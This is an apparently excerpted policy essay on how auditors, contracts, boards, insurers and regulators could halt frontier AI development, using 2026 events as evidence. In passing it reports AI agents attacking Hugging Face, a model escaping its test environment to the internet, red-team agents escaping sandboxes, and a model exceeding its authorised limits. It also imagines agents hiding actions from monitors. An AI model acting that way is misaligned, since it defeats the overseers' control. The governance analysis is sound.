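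### Independence, deadlines and penalties

A developer can influence an auditor without paying it. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, but in June OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol before publication.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) recommends standard contract terms, so that developers cannot shop for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors. It also calls for a body to supervise auditors, modelled on the one that oversees financial auditors in the United States, with the power to revoke their accreditation. Under Gujarat's old system, the regulator could withdraw an auditor's certificate, but false reports were still common. The new body would probably have to repeat some of the auditors' tests for the threat of revocation to deter false reports.

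A deadline for officials can protect either the project's owner or the public, depending on what happens if they do nothing. The Diablo Canyon reactor stayed shut while the Nuclear Regulatory Commission was deciding, so a deadline would have protected the utility. BreEZe continued while California's officials waited, so a deadline would have protected the public. A law on AI audits would need to specify whether a model stays on hold or goes ahead if the official misses the deadline.

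The size of the sanction matters because no regulator can physically prevent a company from using its own computers. A developer with revenue of $20 billion a year that expects a new model to add 10%, or $2 billion a year, would lose about $330 million in revenue from a two-month delay. The $1 million maximum for a first violation in Illinois would hardly affect its decision. Even the European Union's maximum, about $600 million for this company, would deter it only if it thought the chance of paying was above about 56%, leaving aside harm to its reputation.

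### Stopping a release by contract or through the board

A developer could agree by contract not to release a model until an evaluator had reported, or until 30 days after the evaluator raised a serious objection. Enforcing this would be difficult. An evaluator loses no money when a developer releases a model early, so a court might award it little in damages. The contract would probably need to set a large payment for a breach or let the evaluator ask a court to block the release. Even then, the developer could refuse to renew the contract after the first delay.

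No outside evaluator is known to have the right to halt a frontier AI developer's project. OpenAI describes outside evaluations as a supplement to its own. The reviewers' hold points at Midland came closest to such a right, but the owner also needed the regulator's agreement to proceed.

A company that supplies computing power could enforce a stop clause more easily because it could switch off the computers. But NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that Anthropic relies on Microsoft, Amazon and Google for computing infrastructure and has warned investors that major cloud providers also compete with it. A supplier could use the clause to delay a rival's product, unless the clause required a finding from an independent auditor first.

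A developer's board could adopt a rule that a release must wait until a committee has answered the auditor in writing. The board could act faster than a legislature, but it could also repeal the rule. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is a separate body meant to protect the company's public mission. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the company's share prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. He considers the trust good for governance but not for AI safety. An auditor who convinced the trust that a model was dangerous might therefore still fail to stop it. No known halt at a frontier developer began with an auditor's report to a board committee.

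### Insurers, governments and customers

An insurer could refuse to cover a developer that lacks a satisfactory audit. Brundage and colleagues suggest that governments settle whether insurers may exclude AI risks from their policies, and require frontier developers that sell to government to carry explicit cover for those risks. A developer would then lose its government contracts if no insurer accepted it.

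Insurance is better suited to ordinary losses than to catastrophes, because an insurer pays only up to the policy's limit. If a model had a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion of harm, the expected harm would be $1 billion a year. An insurer with a $1 billion limit would expect to pay $1 million a year, so its premium would reflect a thousandth of the expected harm. No insurer is known to have made a frontier developer delay a model.

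Brundage and colleagues also want governments to require audits of the AI they buy, with the strictest requirements for uses such as health and defence. This could influence a developer that depends on government contracts. But federal agencies paid for most of Rhode Island's benefits system and obtained only a 60-day delay. A condition on what a government buys also would not directly restrict how the developer uses the model internally. Here too, no developer is known to have delayed a model to meet such a condition.

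Large private customers could make the same demand, but in September 2026 customers put the opposite pressure on OpenAI. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that so many people were using the new Astra model that OpenAI temporarily stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro service. This was two months after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

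Employees may have more influence. Amodei writes that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice attracted them to Anthropic. He says a few such messages almost always make those companies much more interested in the practice. However, he is an executive who benefits from this account, and he gives no example of a delayed model. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, worries that candidates may praise the practice mainly to fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead the other companies about how much it matters.

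There is also some evidence from OpenAI, where chief executive Sam Altman told staff he was open to a voluntary pause coordinated with rivals, according to Siddiqui. He said this after resignations and public warnings by former researchers. But OpenAI had also just disclosed serious security failures, and it is hard to know which mattered more.

### Three versions of Anthropic's prospectus

A company that sells shares to the public must describe its important risks in a prospectus, and US investors can sue if the prospectus materially misleads them. An adverse audit can add to this legal pressure, much as it would under the Illinois ban on misleading statements.

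Zinner compared three versions of Anthropic's prospectus and found that the company had changed its account of one risk twice in about two weeks. On 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration in its research until afterwards. On 2 November, it said that this had already happened and warned that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for doubling its pace. On 10 November, it said that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

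METR may have contributed to this decision. It had published its two reviews on 5 November. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR as writing that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold already. But Anthropic had issued its warning three days before METR published. Anthropic may have known METR's conclusions by then, because METR had finished the work on 29 October, or it may have reached the same view from its own data.

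The listing is the best evidence that a route that required no new law changed what a frontier developer told the public. Zinner found no separate announcement of the decision in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page, so without the prospectus the public might have learned of it later.

The disclosure did not stop Anthropic from listing on 19 November and raising $81.3 billion, according to UA.News. The company was still "evaluating the implications" of crossing the threshold. Its policy includes plans for closer monitoring and more security research once the threshold is crossed, but Anthropic says it cannot commit on its own to the stricter measures it recommends for the whole industry.

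Investors did not obviously punish Anthropic for delaying its next model. Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος reports that the company's shares rose 5% on 30 November, the day it announced the delay. One day's trading proves little, particularly after an unsteady first week, but the rise does not support the fear that a delay would make the share price collapse.

### Who halted work in 2026

The companies themselves ordered every known halt.

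| When | What stopped | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| August | Some of OpenAI's training for two weeks, and its largest planned run until 28 August | Security failures, including the attack on Hugging Face |
| 20 September to 1 October | Training and internal use of OpenAI's most capable models | A research model had reached the internet |
| September | The release of OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | The model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests |
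| November to January | Pretraining of Anthropic's next model | Anthropic wanted better security and alignment |

*OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused training in August and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its test environment. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, September 2026) gives the dates. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI traced it to its own agents. So Hugging Face, which raised the alarm, was an outsider but not an auditor. METR and Redwood published their investigation on 26 August, eight days after OpenAI announced the pause.

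OpenAI's September pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI had teams of AI agents attack its defences, and they found ways to escape their test environments, move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI repaired the weaknesses and restarted training without waiting for outside approval or for METR and Redwood to verify its repairs after the summer pilot.

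OpenAI also shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after its own tests, as Reuters reported in September 2026. It is not publicly known whether any outside evaluator had examined the model.

Anthropic announced its delay less than four weeks after METR's reviews, so METR's findings could have influenced it. But Amodei says Anthropic acted proactively and not because of an incident (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). The delay is also partial, because Anthropic continued smaller research projects, which Amodei expects to make up some of the lost time. He says the company will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its security by January, but no outsider can require it to.

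In February 2026, Anthropic's new Responsible Scaling Policy dropped an earlier pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that month that, under the new policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The November delay shows that the company may still slow down on its own. But an auditor can do little to enforce a promise that the company can rewrite. Illinois has a similar problem, because developers there can change their safety frameworks.

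### Should auditors be able to decide?

An auditor with its own power to stop a model could act much faster than a public authority, because an embedded evaluator might see a dangerous result on the day it appears. California's officials read about failing projects for years. The auditor's decision could also be more credible than the developer's. Anthropic admits in its prospectus that it regularly makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough to release, and that it may fail to identify dangerous abilities. It also says that new models could arrive too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. A company under that pressure has an obvious reason to decide uncertain cases in its own favour.

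But few people are qualified to make such decisions. METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, has said that it struggles to hire enough researchers, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*. Qualified people also disagree with each other. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* notes that METR's team had some disagreements about Anthropic's pace. METR can explain such a disagreement in a report, but someone with the power to halt a project has to choose a side. The evidence from schools and juries suggests that some evaluators with that power would soften their findings.

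It is also unclear who would hold the auditor responsible for a bad decision. METR's president, Chris Painter, says METR is accountable to the public, but the public did not appoint METR and cannot remove its leaders. If METR wrongly stopped a model that would have helped doctors, patients could not challenge the decision unless a law let them.

Developers in other countries might keep working while an American company paused. Amodei considers a full pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first. He wants slower development, with tighter controls on chips going to China and on Chinese access to data centres abroad. Mowshowitz thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei suggests and that the danger from China is manageable. Their disagreement matters most for a long halt. A two-week hold to repair a monitoring system would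 give competitors little time to catch up, and OpenAI has already accepted a pause of almost that length.

Competition within one country is easier to deal with, because a law can apply to every developer there. OpenAI says its September pause had a "real competitive cost" and that it often doesn't know whether its rivals follow comparable standards. A law that bound OpenAI and its rivals alike would reduce that disadvantage.

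### Letting the auditor start a public decision

Amodei proposes a compromise in which government agencies or outside organisations they license would test frontier models, and the government could block a release, a training run or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk. He wants officials to follow a "well-defined administrative process" to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. The government could also block training or use if a model's abilities passed certain limits without matching improvements in safeguards, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). OpenAI has also proposed requiring proof of adequate safeguards at successive thresholds, but 凤凰网 reports that the company did not explain who would enforce this.

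Mowshowitz supports mandatory audits but doubts that the proposal would force anyone to act. He asks who would judge whether a company's risk report was good enough, and expects a reluctant developer could satisfy the wording while ignoring the purpose. He notes that Anthropic already wrote one framework to comply with California's law and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate document. An auditor would need to check the rules that staff actually follow, because otherwise a developer could pass by promising little in its legal framework.

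An automatic short hold would be one way to make officials act. If an auditor found, for example, that agents could hide their actions from the monitors, the developer would have to stop using the model for new internal work for 14 days. During that time, the developer could fix the fault and ask the auditor to retest the model. The authority would have to lift, narrow or extend the hold by the fourteenth day and publish its reasons. If it missed the deadline, the hold could continue for up to 16 more days and then expire, so that neither side could rely indefinitely on the authority's failure to decide.

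Such a rule would have prevented OpenAI from resuming training in October while the summer's repairs remained unverified, unless the authority had agreed or the hold had expired. A mistaken hold would also be expensive. The developer that expected $2 billion a year from a new model would lose about $77 million in revenue from a 14-day delay. An appeal decided within those two weeks would reduce the loss, but the authority would need enough experts of its own to rule that quickly.

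In the United States, any such law would have to get through a divided government. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027 and have promised to make AI regulation a priority. Steven Cohen of Columbia University told Stanton he expected the Trump administration to veto whatever they passed. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan thought Republicans had seen the consequences of inaction and might cooperate.
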